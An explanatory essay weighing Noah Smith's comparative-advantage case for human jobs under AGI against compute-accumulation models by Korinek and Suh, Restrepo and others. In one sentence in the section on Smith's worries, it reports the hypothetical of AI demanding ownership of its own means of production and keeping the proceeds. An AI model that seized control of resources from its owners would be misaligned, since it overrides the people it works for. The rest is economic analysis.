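# Noah Smith's comparative-advantage argument for human jobs, and the reply that compute can be accumulated

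## Smith's argument and the economics behind it

Many people who build AI expect wages to collapse if machines can do all human work. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argued against them on 17 March 2024 in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith grants that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but still thinks it "possible — perhaps even likely" that the vast majority of people will have good-paying jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. He reasons that computing power, or compute, will always be limited, and that its owners will have more valuable uses for it than replacing a hairdresser. His critics reply that compute is a kind of capital, and that investors can keep adding to it until it is no longer scarce enough to protect anyone's wage.

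Whether people have work, what the work pays, and what part of total income goes to wages (the labor share) are separate questions. Everyone can have a job at very low pay. People can also earn more every year while the labor share falls, if the economy grows faster than wages.

Part of the 2024 post sits behind a paywall. Smith's 2026 repost under the same title carries the full text, with a new introduction.

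Smith argues against the view, which he attributes to technologists, that automation squeezes people into fewer and fewer tasks, where they compete with one another and drive down pay. So far, the opposite has happened. The median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, and people now work in occupations, such as dance therapist, that did not exist in 1950. But past machines could do only some things, so Smith does not rest his case on this record. He considers the harder case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that, with a little help from robotics, learns to do everything a person can do, including programming better AI.

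### Absolute and comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage in a task, which Smith also calls a "competitive advantage", if it is better at the task than another producer. It has a comparative advantage if it can do the task at a lower opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it gives up. Smith points out that most people who hear "comparative advantage" for the first time think it means absolute advantage.

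In *Comparative Advantage*, Boudreaux explains the difference with two people alone on an island. Ann and Bob live on fish and bananas, and without trade each spends half the month fishing and half gathering bananas. The quantities below are monthly, with bananas counted in bunches.

| | If gathering only | If fishing only | Consumes without trade | Consumes with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 bananas | 200 fish | 50 bananas, 100 fish | 50 bananas, 113 fish |
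| Bob | 50 bananas | 50 fish | 25 bananas, 25 fish | 25 bananas, 37 fish |

Ann is twice as good as Bob at gathering and four times as good at fishing. She gives up two fish for every bunch of bananas she gathers, while Bob gives up only one. The island therefore loses fewer fish when Bob gathers the bananas, even though he is the worse gatherer. Once they trade, he gathers all month, she shifts most of her time to fishing, and he gives her 25 bunches for 37 fish. Neither works longer or gets better at anything, but the island ends up with 25 more fish, 13 for Ann and 12 for Bob.

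The example does not set a price. Boudreaux notes that both of them gain at any price between half a bunch and a whole bunch per fish. If Bob sold his entire month's harvest, he could get anywhere from just over 50 fish to nearly 100, depending on the price. At the low end, he does hardly better than if he had fished alone, and if 50 fish a month are too few to live on, trade at that price will not give him enough.

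A further condition of comparative advantage is that the stronger producer cannot simply expand, which is part of why the weaker one keeps its place. This matters a good deal when the stronger producer is a data center. The condition goes back to Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), which compared two countries. In Portugal, a year's wine takes the labor of 80 men and a year's cloth the labor of 90. In England, the same wine takes 120 men and the same cloth 100. Ricardo showed that Portugal, though better at both, should still make wine and buy its cloth from England. But he added that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if the capital and labor that made English cloth moved to Portugal and both goods were made there. He thought this didn't happen because owners distrust foreign governments with their money and people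 dislike leaving home. Capital moves easily within one country, from London to Yorkshire in his example, so he thought nobody there could exchange the labor of 100 men for the labor of 80.

### From the typist to the doctor

Smith illustrates the argument with Marc, a venture capitalist who types almost inhumanly fast. Marc still hires a secretary, even though the secretary is worse than he is at everything the firm needs, because an hour he spends on letters is an hour away from deals, which are worth far more. Smith had already used Marc to make this point in *Generative AI*, an earlier post written with roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher. Smith says they took the example from a textbook by Greg Mankiw, who got the idea from Paul Samuelson.

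Marc does not do both jobs because there is only one of him and his day has only so many hours. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, a limit that binds one producer and not the other. When the blogger Steve Newman pressed him by email that same month, in an exchange published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Smith answered that for comparative advantage to work "you need some sort of producer-specific constraint".

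Smith then looks for a resource that limits AI the way time limits Marc. He settles on compute, because AI uses it every time it runs and human brains and muscles use none. Energy doesn't work, since people need it too. A 2026 post on Econlib, an economics site, also treats time as the binding constraint for people and compute as the binding constraint for AI. Smith argues that the world has a finite amount of compute at any moment, no matter how much that is or how fast companies build more.

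The analogy between Marc's time and compute is loose, because a company can buy more chips but Marc cannot add hours to his day. Economists call an input accumulable if people can increase its stock by investing, as with machines, and fixed if nobody can increase its total supply, as with land or minerals. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model output and wages on the way to AGI and class compute as accumulable, along with robots, power plants and factories. They expect chips and the plants that make them to be bottlenecks in the short term, but they count both as reproducible. Compute is therefore finite on any given day, as Smith says, but its supply can grow over decades, unlike the hours in Marc's day.

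Compute is finite, so its owners have to choose where to use it. Once AI can do practically anything, the cost of using compute for one job is the value of the best other job it could be doing, and owners therefore pass over low-value uses. In Smith's example, one gigaflop of compute (a toy unit here) can produce $1,000 of value by handling a one-hour medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment means a net loss of $1,000.

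Smith does not say what the doctor's hour would be worth in another job, only that it would be worth much less. Assuming it is worth $50, she and the AI produce $1,050 if the AI sees the patient and she does the other job. If the AI does the engineering and she sees the patient, they produce $2,200. So it pays to hire the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better at her job.

That result is valid, and pointing out how good AI will be does not refute it. But it only concerns whether she works. Her hourly pay could be anywhere from $50, below which she would take the other job, to $200, the full value of what she produces in an hour. Her share of the combined output is at most 9%.

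The example also holds prices and the amount of compute fixed. Suppose somebody builds a second gigaflop, and the best engineering project left for it is worth only $700. If the new gigaflop goes to that project and the human doctor keeps her patient, the two produce $900. If it takes over the appointment and she moves to the $50 job, they produce $1,050, so it pays to replace her. This is true whenever the best remaining use of compute is worth less than $850. Her job is safe only as long as there are enough projects worth more than that to use all the compute people build, and Smith expects a richer society to keep supplying them.

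### Why the jobs might pay well

In their joint post, Smith and roon wrote that whether future jobs pay better or worse than today's depends partly on whether AI's skills resemble human skills or complement them. They argued that the generative AI of the time worked very differently from people. In his 2024 post, Smith grants that AI is better at everything, so he can no longer rely on that difference to explain why wages would be high. He instead attributes high wages to the growth of total wealth.

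Smith argues that if AI makes the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year, society will soon become extremely rich. If gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, reached $10 million per person in 2024 dollars, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Whatever work people have a comparative advantage in would therefore probably pay well.

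Smith's optimism about pay is compatible with a very small labor share. American GDP per person was roughly $85,000 in 2024. If population stays level, it would reach $10 million in about 26 years at 20% growth, or about 50 years at 10%. A $300 haircut would then take the same share of a $10 million income as a $2.55 haircut takes of an $85,000 income. A barber who gave ten $300 haircuts a day, 250 days a year, would take in $750,000, which is a very high income by 2024 standards but 7.5% of the average in the barber's own society.

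But the price can be lower than what a customer would be willing to pay. People with $10 million a year will pay $300 for a haircut if that is what haircuts cost. If a robot gives an equally good one for $5, a human barber has to charge something near $5 or find customers who want a human barber. The $300 price therefore holds only if enough customers prefer a person or if the robot's haircut stays expensive, which requires compute to stay scarce relative to the uses people have for it. The money also has to reach people who will spend it on human services. GDP per person is an average, so it can be high even when most income goes to a few people, who would buy only a limited number of haircuts.

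Comparative advantage guarantees Bob some gain over not trading, but it does not guarantee him any particular number of fish. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of today's wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no economic law ensures as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any given threshold. It adds that the market wage for a large part of human labor could fall below subsistence, the lowest wage on which a person can live. Even the Econlib post, which is hopeful about human work, says that the principle does not determine how the gains are divided.

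Smith writes that somewhere in the developed world there is probably a worker who is worse than you at every possible job skill, and that this worker more than likely earns a decent living. This is a fair observation, and it suggests that a rich society raises the pay of people who are not especially productive. But that worker's wage holds up because capable people are scarce, and employers cannot order another thousand copies of you. With AGI, it is an open question whether capable machines would be scarce in the same way.

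Smith still claims too much on this point in the introduction to the repost, where he writes that if there are constraints on AI that do not apply to people, comparative advantage "will make sure humans still have good jobs". Comparative advantage would ensure only that there is some gain from employing people. The claim that the jobs would be good depends on the argument about wealth, which has its own assumptions.

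### What Smith does not promise

Elsewhere Smith's claims are more guarded than his title. One heading in the full text reads "'Possible' doesn't mean 'guaranteed'", and in the repost he complains that most readers thought he was promising plentiful, well-paid jobs no matter how good AI gets, though he concedes that the headline and opening could leave that impression. He notes that economists devised comparative advantage to explain international trade, and that trade theorists have since found many other forces at work, including those in Paul Krugman's New Trade Theory. The limitation that scares him most is that people might share the fate of horses if AI's demand for energy drove up its price. Motor vehicles displaced horses despite the horses' comparative advantage in pulling things.

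Smith has three other worries that would remain even if people kept their jobs. One is inequality. He thinks AI might reduce the premium that people earn for their skills and greatly increase what the owners of hardware and models earn. He does not expect doctors and hairdressers to be content with a 10% raise if Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia become quadrillionaires. Comparative advantage is equally consistent with this 10% raise and with the outcome he described a few paragraphs earlier, in which haircuts cost $300 and pay kept rising.

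Smith also worries about how the economy would adjust. The decline of the American Rust Belt and the "China shock", the wave of factory job losses that followed the growth of Chinese imports, showed that workers and companies adapt far less smoothly than economic models assume. AI could quickly change which jobs humans do, and those changes could later reverse. Smith imagines that AI takes over doctoring for a decade, until the rising opportunity cost of compute makes human doctors worth hiring again. By then the medical schools would have withered. The arithmetic of the doctor example leaves out the time and money needed to switch back.

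Smith's last worry is that AI will successfully demand ownership of its own means of production. Throughout the post, he assumes that people own AI and therefore receive its profits, but he admits that this might stop being true. The $300 haircut depends on the same assumption, because the barber's customers are rich from what AI produces. If AI systems kept the proceeds, GDP could reach $10 million per person while those customers had no more to spend than before.

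## Korinek and Suh's model of wages when machines can be accumulated

In the doctor example, adding a second gigaflop of compute was enough for the doctor to lose her patient to AI. Korinek and Suh study what happens to wages when investors keep adding machines for decades. In their model, automation takes tasks away from people, while saving adds machines that make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages depend on which of these processes is faster and on whether any human tasks remain.

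### How the model works

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation each one needs. Machines can do every task up to a frontier, I, which rises as computing improves. Only people can do the tasks beyond it. Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, from 0 (none) to 1 (full automation). The other symbols are:

- K is capital, meaning all the machines that people can build more of, compute included. It grows when households save part of their income.
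- L is labor.
- Y is output, and A is the general level of productivity.
- w is the wage of one unit of labor, and R is the return on one unit of capital, or what its owner earns by renting it out.
- σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is below 1 here, so tasks complement one another, and people's tasks become more valuable when machines get more of theirs done.

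In the model, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labor in any task that machines can do. Wages adjust until everyone has work, so the model can predict pay and the labor share but not unemployment.

As long as labor is scarce, machines do everything they can, people do the rest, and output is

Y = A [Φ^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5, this simplifies to Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]. The wage is the output that one more unit of labor would add, or w = Y²(1−Φ)² / (A L²). The table gives the results for A = 1, K = 10 and L = 1. Its second and third columns divide the machines and the workers by the share of tasks they cover, to show how thinly each is spread.

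| Tasks automated | Machines per automated task | Labor per human-only task | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 10/11 (91%) or more | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9% |

In this example, the wage is 1 with no automation and peaks when about 70% of tasks are automated. It rises at first because machines are plentiful relative to the tasks they can do. Automating more tasks raises output a lot and lets people concentrate on the work that only they can do. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks, where each extra worker adds less. At 50% automation, each automated task has ten times as many machines as each remaining task has workers, so automating another task brings a large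 gain in output. At 90%, the two numbers are nearly equal, so automating another task adds almost nothing to output but still crowds workers into fewer tasks.

Machines and workers are equally thick on the ground when K/Φ = L/(1−Φ), which means when

Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

When K/L is 10, this threshold share is 10/11. Above it, labor is no longer scarcer than capital. Some people go back to doing tasks that machines can also do, output is A(K + L), and w = R = A. The threshold doesn't depend on σ, so it stays the same even when tasks are very strong complements.

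Raising K to 100 would move the peak to 90% automation, where the wage would be about 30, and the threshold to 99%. The wage would still end up at 1. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves more generally that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the highest attainable wage depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. It estimates that more automation would still raise average wages today, which puts the economy before the peak.

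### The race between automation and saving

The table holds capital at 10, but a high return on capital gives people a reason to build more. Once nearly everything is automated, capital in the model grows at a rate of (A − ρ − δ)/η, where δ is the rate at which machines wear out, ρ is how impatient households are, and η is how strongly they resist postponing consumption. Korinek and Suh's simulations use 0.5 for A, 0.04 for ρ, 0.1 for δ and 2 for η, which gives growth of 18% a year.

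They first suppose that tasks have no upper limit of complexity, so that machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year but never take over all of them. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over no more than 9% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output. At 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so the labor share falls toward zero. (In the paper's formal statement, the labor share goes to one in this range, which looks like a slip, since in the proof capital's share goes to one.) Above 18%, saving can't keep up with automation. Wages drop to A and stay there, even though there will always be tasks that only people can do.

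Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios, each starting with about 61% of tasks automated and a labor share of 66%. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because the speed of automation is an assumption.

In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take on 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages and capital income rise roughly together. In the second scenario, full automation arrives after 20 years, a date Korinek and Suh base on predictions by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If full automation takes only 5 years, the collapse comes after about 3. With their starting values, the wage works out to about 1.4 initially and 0.5 after the collapse, a fall of almost two thirds. Output goes on to grow by 18% a year.

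In the fourth scenario, a burst of progress automates a large share of tasks within a few years, but some tasks still can't be automated, for legal or cultural reasons, for example. Wages collapse in this scenario too, because so much labor is suddenly competing with machines. But people keep saving, and by around year 9 there are enough machines to make labor scarce again, so wages recover and start to grow.

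### Compute as specific capital

In the baseline model, any machine can do any automated task. But a tractor can't be turned into a chip, so in the section "Compute as Specific Capital" Korinek and Suh instead assume that each machine can do only the task it was built for. They ask what happens when a breakthrough suddenly makes a block of tasks automatable before anyone has built the compute to do them, and suggest that the rise of large language models may be such a case.

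In the economy from the table, half of all tasks are automated, K is 10 and the wage is 3.3. If a breakthrough makes another 30% of tasks automatable, 20% remain that only people can do.

At first there is no compute for the new tasks, so people keep doing them. The first chips do exactly what a worker does, so they earn the same 3.3, while an older machine earns only 0.03. All new investment therefore goes into compute. As compute accumulates, it displaces people from these tasks into the remaining 20%, and the wage falls. The return on compute falls with it, because chips and workers can still do the same work.

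Once there are 1.5 units of compute, no one works in the block any longer and the wage has reached its minimum of 2.6. After that, each added chip increases the supply of something that human work complements, without displacing anyone, so the wage rises while the return on compute keeps falling. At 6 units, compute earns 0.39, the same as every older machine, and the wage has reached 6.25. Compute has become, in Korinek and Suh's words, "just another form of capital earning the market rate of return". Further investment goes into all kinds of machines and raises wages more.

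The recovery depends entirely on the 20% of tasks that the breakthrough did not automate. If the breakthrough had automated the whole half that people were still doing, the displaced workers would have had no tasks left to move to.

| Machines added since the breakthrough | Wage if 20% of tasks stay human-only | Wage if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
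| 9 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 1 |

Smith is right about the first row. While compute is scarce, people keep doing work that AI could do, and they earn well from it. But the high value of compute in its best uses, which protects the human doctor in his example, also makes it profitable for investors to build more.

So adding machines helps workers if some tasks remain that only people can do and there are enough machines to make labor scarce. With 99% of tasks automated, wages rise above A only once K/L passes 99, and with all tasks automated they never do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach the same result in a related model, where accumulation stops raising wages once capital and labor are interchangeable at the margin. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, also find that growth is explosive but long-run wages stagnate when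 automation eventually becomes complete.

A newer model shows how much accumulation can affect wages before that point. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030. If investors supply only 1% more capital when the return on it rises by 1%, the average wage ends up 9.2% lower than it would have been without AI. If they supply 3% more, the average wage is 9.7% higher, and if they supply any amount at an unchanged return, it is 30.1% higher. The labor share falls from 60% to between 41% and 49% in all three cases.

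Society could also decide to keep some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh mention the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They also calculate that a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible in the 20-year scenario would leave automation alone for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had. Allowing the automation and taxing part of the extra output would presumably support workers with less loss.

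### Smith's reading of the model

Smith recommends the model in "Update 2", a note near the end of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He writes that if AI can do anything, the returns to labor and capital become equal, and that wages would suffer a big but partial collapse. Both points are correct, since wages in the model never fall below A. But he also says the collapse would come "very abruptly at the end", when machines take over the last task, and that human labor would strongly complement machines until then.

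This is true only in a limiting case. If savers always added machines until the return fell to the lowest they would accept, wages would rise until the last task was automated and then drop immediately to A. Korinek and Suh treat this path as an upper bound. In practice, saving takes time, and if automation is fast, wages start falling much earlier. In the worked example, the wage has fallen three quarters from its peak when a tenth of tasks are still reserved for people. In the 5-year simulation, wages collapse about two years before full automation.

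The finding that wages fall abruptly is more robust than the finding that they fall at the end. When Korinek and Suh lower σ to 0.2, so that tasks complement one another more strongly, the wage falls by about 85% as the automated share goes from 83% to 91%. Many workers would also lose pay before the average wage falls. In a variant where people differ in the hardest task they can do, each worker's pay drops to A when the automation frontier passes their skill level, while workers still ahead of it can gain.

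Smith says that wages explode in scenarios where a few tasks remain that only humans can do. In the model, such tasks are not enough, because wages collapse if automation proceeds faster than saving adds capital, even though the tasks never run out.

He also says that comparative advantage still matters after the collapse, but it doesn't in this model. One machine replaces one worker in every task, so both give up the same amount by doing any given task. The wage stays at A because a worker still produces A.

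Smith's argument would be stronger in a model where machines and people have different strengths. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their earlier level once the capital stock catches up. If their skills differ, gains from trade must raise the existing workers' earnings as a group, though some of them may lose. In the same way, wages stagnate only if machines are perfect substitutes for people. If they are close but imperfect substitutes, wages rise rapidly with output. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find that building up artificial labor lowers people's total income from work if it replaces them easily and raises that income if it doesn't. They add that near full automation, total labor income can shrink because there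 are fewer jobs, even while average pay in the remaining jobs rises.

### What a wage of A would buy

The model doesn't determine whether people could live on a wage of A. A unit of capital is defined as the amount of machinery that does the work of one unit of labor, so w = A means only that a worker earns as much as the machine that could replace her. In the simulations, A is 0.5 and one unit of output buys one unit of capital, so her yearly wage is half the price of that machine. She would earn $100,000 if the machine cost $200,000, but only $1,000 if it cost $2,000. The model doesn't specify the machine's price in dollars, so it is equally consistent with a comfortable wage and with one below subsistence.

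A could also grow. Korinek and Suh extend the model so that machines do research as well, which raises A and wages along with it. Let Γ be the share of research tasks that machines can do, and let θ measure how far existing knowledge helps (above zero) or hinders (below zero) new discoveries. In their extension, growth speeds up without limit once

Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

If θ is 0 and machines do half of all research tasks, growth becomes explosive when they also do more than half of production tasks. If ideas get much harder to find, with θ at −2, machines need to do more than five sixths of production tasks. Wages then grow explosively too, although the labor share keeps falling. Taken literally, the model implies that output becomes infinite in finite time, which can't happen. Korinek and Suh expect inputs in fixed supply to eventually hold growth back.

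Newer estimates of this effect differ greatly. In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks. They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and say their figure is probably a lower bound.

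Whether faster progress helps wages also depends on what it improves. In Korinek and Suh's extension, general productivity, A, raises the output of people and machines equally. Trammell and Korinek let robots improve separately, so that a given amount of capital replaces more and more workers. Wages then fall if robots improve too much faster than general productivity. If equipment accounts for a third of output and robots get 30% better each year, general productivity has to grow by 10% a year to keep wages level.

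## Whether abundant compute raises or lowers human pay

Some of Smith's readers objected that compute would not stay scarce. Johannes Hoefler, whose comment Smith quotes in the first update to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, expected AI to become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had, and asked what would then be left of the argument. Another reader pointed out that AI is a digital file, like a song. The owner of a song can copy the file and play it both to the world's richest person for $1,000 and to a neighbor for $1, without having to choose between them.

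The point about copying fails because, although a copy of an AI model costs almost nothing to make, each running copy uses chips that could be running something else. A third reader's arithmetic is harder to answer. Suppose an AI stock trader costs a cent an hour to run and makes $1,000. Owners will run more of them, but the billionth won't make $1,000, because stock trading doesn't yield a trillion dollars an hour in profit. Once an extra trader makes less than the $100 an hour that an AI doctor would, owners start running AI doctors instead. They stop only when one more doctor is worth a cent an hour, and by then a human doctor would have to charge less than a cent an hour to compete.

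Smith answered that comparative advantage depends on the value AI could produce elsewhere, not on what it costs to run. In the update, he argues that abundant AI makes society richer, and that a richer society wants more from AI. This demand raises the price of AI's most productive uses, so using it for the least productive ones becomes uneconomical. He concludes that AI's opportunity cost goes "up and up and up, without limit", and that no quantity of compute makes comparative advantage irrelevant.

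Smith is right that people would still have a comparative advantage however much compute there is. But a worker's pay depends on the value of the last unit of compute, and Smith's argument is mostly about the total value that AI produces. More compute gives people more income to spend on AI, but it also increases the supply of AI. The price of compute rises only if demand grows faster than supply, and Smith doesn't show that it would.

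### What it costs to replace the doctor

In Smith's example, one gigaflop produces $1,000 of medical care in an hour and a human doctor produces $200. The other figures here are not his. If owners can divide compute as they like, a fifth of a gigaflop can do the doctor's work. When a gigaflop earns $2,000 an hour in engineering, using that fifth to replace her costs $400 an hour in lost engineering income, twice the value of her work. So nobody replaces her, and she can earn up to $200 an hour.

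Now suppose people build so much compute that one more gigaflop earns only $100. Replacing her then costs $20, so no clinic will pay her more than that. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and a clinic still gains by hiring her at $19, but the most she can earn has fallen by 90%.

She might earn more in another job. If replacing her as a physiotherapist took half a gigaflop, she could earn up to $50 there. Her maximum pay is the price of compute multiplied by the amount needed to replace her in the job where she is hardest to replace.

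It is also unclear how much $20 would buy. If compute is that cheap, many of the things it produces will be cheap too, and she might live better on $20 an hour than she did on $200. Working out whether she would takes a model of the whole economy.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, provides such a model. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, divides the economy into tasks that either people or compute can do. For each task, α is the amount of compute that replaces one person. If L people and Q units of compute work on a task, the amount that gets done is

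X = L + Q/α

He assumes that AGI arrives, so that α eventually settles at a finite number for every task, and that compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so doubling both people and compute doubles output. His model lets α differ between tasks, so AI and people can have different strengths, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model one machine replaces one worker in every task.

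Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if output can keep growing only if people or machines do ever more of the task, or if it becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level, at a bounded price, while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples. The word "bottleneck" is confusing because many people use it for the steps that AI can't do. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, Benzell and Fradkin say a key comment on it at the conference was that Restrepo should rename the term.

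Restrepo proves that AI eventually does all bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + human labor measured in compute)

where A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Before AGI, compute and labor multiply each other, so more compute makes every worker more valuable. Afterward they simply add up. A worker who does a task frees α units of compute for use elsewhere, and that compute is worth A × α. Workers therefore choose the task in which they free the most compute, and their pay is

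wage = A × (compute needed to replace the worker in that task)

This is the compute-equivalent wage. It is the same limit that the doctor faced.

This limit also applies to supplementary work, because owners would automate it if it paid more than the compute-equivalent wage. Restrepo explains that where such work isn't automated, so many people can do it that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presented the survival of most human work as Restrepo's finding, but Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" and adds that such work may offer continuity but not rising wages.

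### Why AI and people stop specializing

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage won't permanently divide tasks between AI and people. Compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so under a permanent division the economy would have more and more of what AI makes and a fixed amount of what people make. If people are doing bottleneck work, its value rises until it is worth using compute there too. He notes that even in Ricardo's theory, only one of two countries has to specialize. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine the price.

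Boudreaux's island works the same way. Ann gathers some of her own bananas even after she starts trading with Bob. If a thousand Anns lived there, a bunch of bananas would trade for two fish, because that is what any Ann gives up to gather a bunch herself. Bob would then get 100 fish for his month's harvest, the most he could get no matter how many more Anns arrived.

A small example, again with made-up numbers, shows how this affects wages. An economy has 100 people and two tasks, and its output is √(X₁ × X₂), so it needs both tasks. Replacing a person takes one unit of compute in task 1 and four units in task 2.

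| Compute | Who does the work | Output | Value of one more unit of compute | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do both tasks | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 100 | AI does task 1, people do task 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 225 | AI does task 1, people do task 2 | 150 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 400 | AI does task 1, people do task 2 | 200 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,000 | AI does both tasks, people do task 2 | 1,100 | 0.25 | 1 | 9% |
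| 400,000 | AI does both tasks, people do task 2 | 100,100 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1% |

Between 100 and 400 units of compute, AI and people specialize completely. As compute grows over this range, its price falls and wages double from 0.5 to 1. Replacing a person in task 2 takes four units of compute, so the most anyone would pay a worker falls with the price of compute, from 2 to 1. The wage reaches this limit at 400 units. Beyond that, extra compute goes into both tasks and the wage stays at 1.

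Abundant compute raises human pay only up to a point. The critics are right that the limit on pay falls as compute accumulates, but wages can still rise until they reach that limit.

Comparative advantage also makes the final wage higher than the wage without AI. If it took four units of compute to replace a person in either task, the final wage would be 0.50, the same as without AI. Better AI does not necessarily lower pay. If AI came to need half as much compute for both tasks, each unit of compute would be worth twice as much and the final wage would still be 1. Pay falls if AI catches up in task 2, where people are relatively stronger.

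### Rising wealth without rising wages

Restrepo proves some of this for his model as a whole. Once AI can do every task, adding compute never raises the value of another unit, because owners turn to the best uses first. But that value doesn't fall to zero, because owners can always spread new compute across all tasks and increase output in proportion. Smith is therefore right that the opportunity cost of compute never disappears, but in this version of the model it doesn't rise without limit.

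Wages stop growing in step with output, and labor's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo compares brains and computers by operations per second. A human brain might perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, all the world's computers about 10²¹ (a 2023 estimate), and the computers of the far future as many as 10⁵⁴. On these numbers, today's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so people still account for nearly all of the total. If computers reached 10⁵⁴, people would account for less than a trillionth of a trillionth.

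This undermines Smith's argument from rising wealth. He expects rich customers to pay $300 for a haircut, but in Restrepo's model the barber can't earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace him. If society gets richer only by adding compute, that cost doesn't go up, so the barber's pay eventually stops rising even as his customers keep getting richer.

Human pay might stay high if customers insisted on human workers, such as barbers. Restrepo doubts that this would last, and asks whether anyone would still visit a human therapist if an AI equal to the best in the world were always available and knew them perfectly. In a published comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the counterexample of sports, where fans pay to see human struggle and achievement. That seems right about athletes, but keeping most people in well-paid work would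 take a great deal of such demand, and Fradkin remarks that the world needs only so many live music performances.

Science could also raise wages. In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets compute do research, which improves the technology that multiplies all output. Technology's growth rate equals compute's growth rate divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Restrepo doesn't spell out the effect on pay, but his formula implies that wages grow at the same rate as technology, because better technology also multiplies what people contribute. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, wages grow by 10% and output by 30%. Opportunity cost would then rise without limit, as Smith says, but because of scientific progress rather than because demand outruns supply. The labor share would still go to zero.

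Finally, AI might remain unable to do some essential work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, take machines far more computation than abstract reasoning. If AI can never do some essential physical task, wages keep up with output and the labor share settles above zero. The same can happen if compute stops growing before AI can take over such work. If physical work can be automated but takes a great deal of compute, the labor share holds up only for a time. In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and the labor share stays near one half in between. The dates mean little, because his model economy has only half a million full-time workers and he appears to use a per-second estimate of the world's compute as a yearly total.

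### Whether workers gain

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. He imagines moving a small group of workers into a "no-AGI zone", where they work as people did before. In the example from the table, 100 people produced 50 units without AI, so ten of them would produce 5 in the zone. With abundant compute, the same ten earn 10, which is what the rest of the economy would lose if they left, so moving them would reduce output. If they earned less than 5, moving them would raise output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them.

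The proof concerns workers as a group, so some people can still earn less than before. It also assumes constant returns to scale, without which ten people might not produce a tenth of what 100 did. Thompson and colleagues question this assumption because Restrepo's production function includes consumers' satisfaction as well as physical output. They note that as people get richer, their spending shifts toward things like healthcare, education and entertainment. Some wants can also be satisfied completely. These changes in demand could help or hurt workers. If richer people mainly wanted care from other people, wages would do better than Restrepo predicts. If people had enough of everything that AI makes, extra compute would become nearly worthless, much as the reader who brought up stock traders argued.

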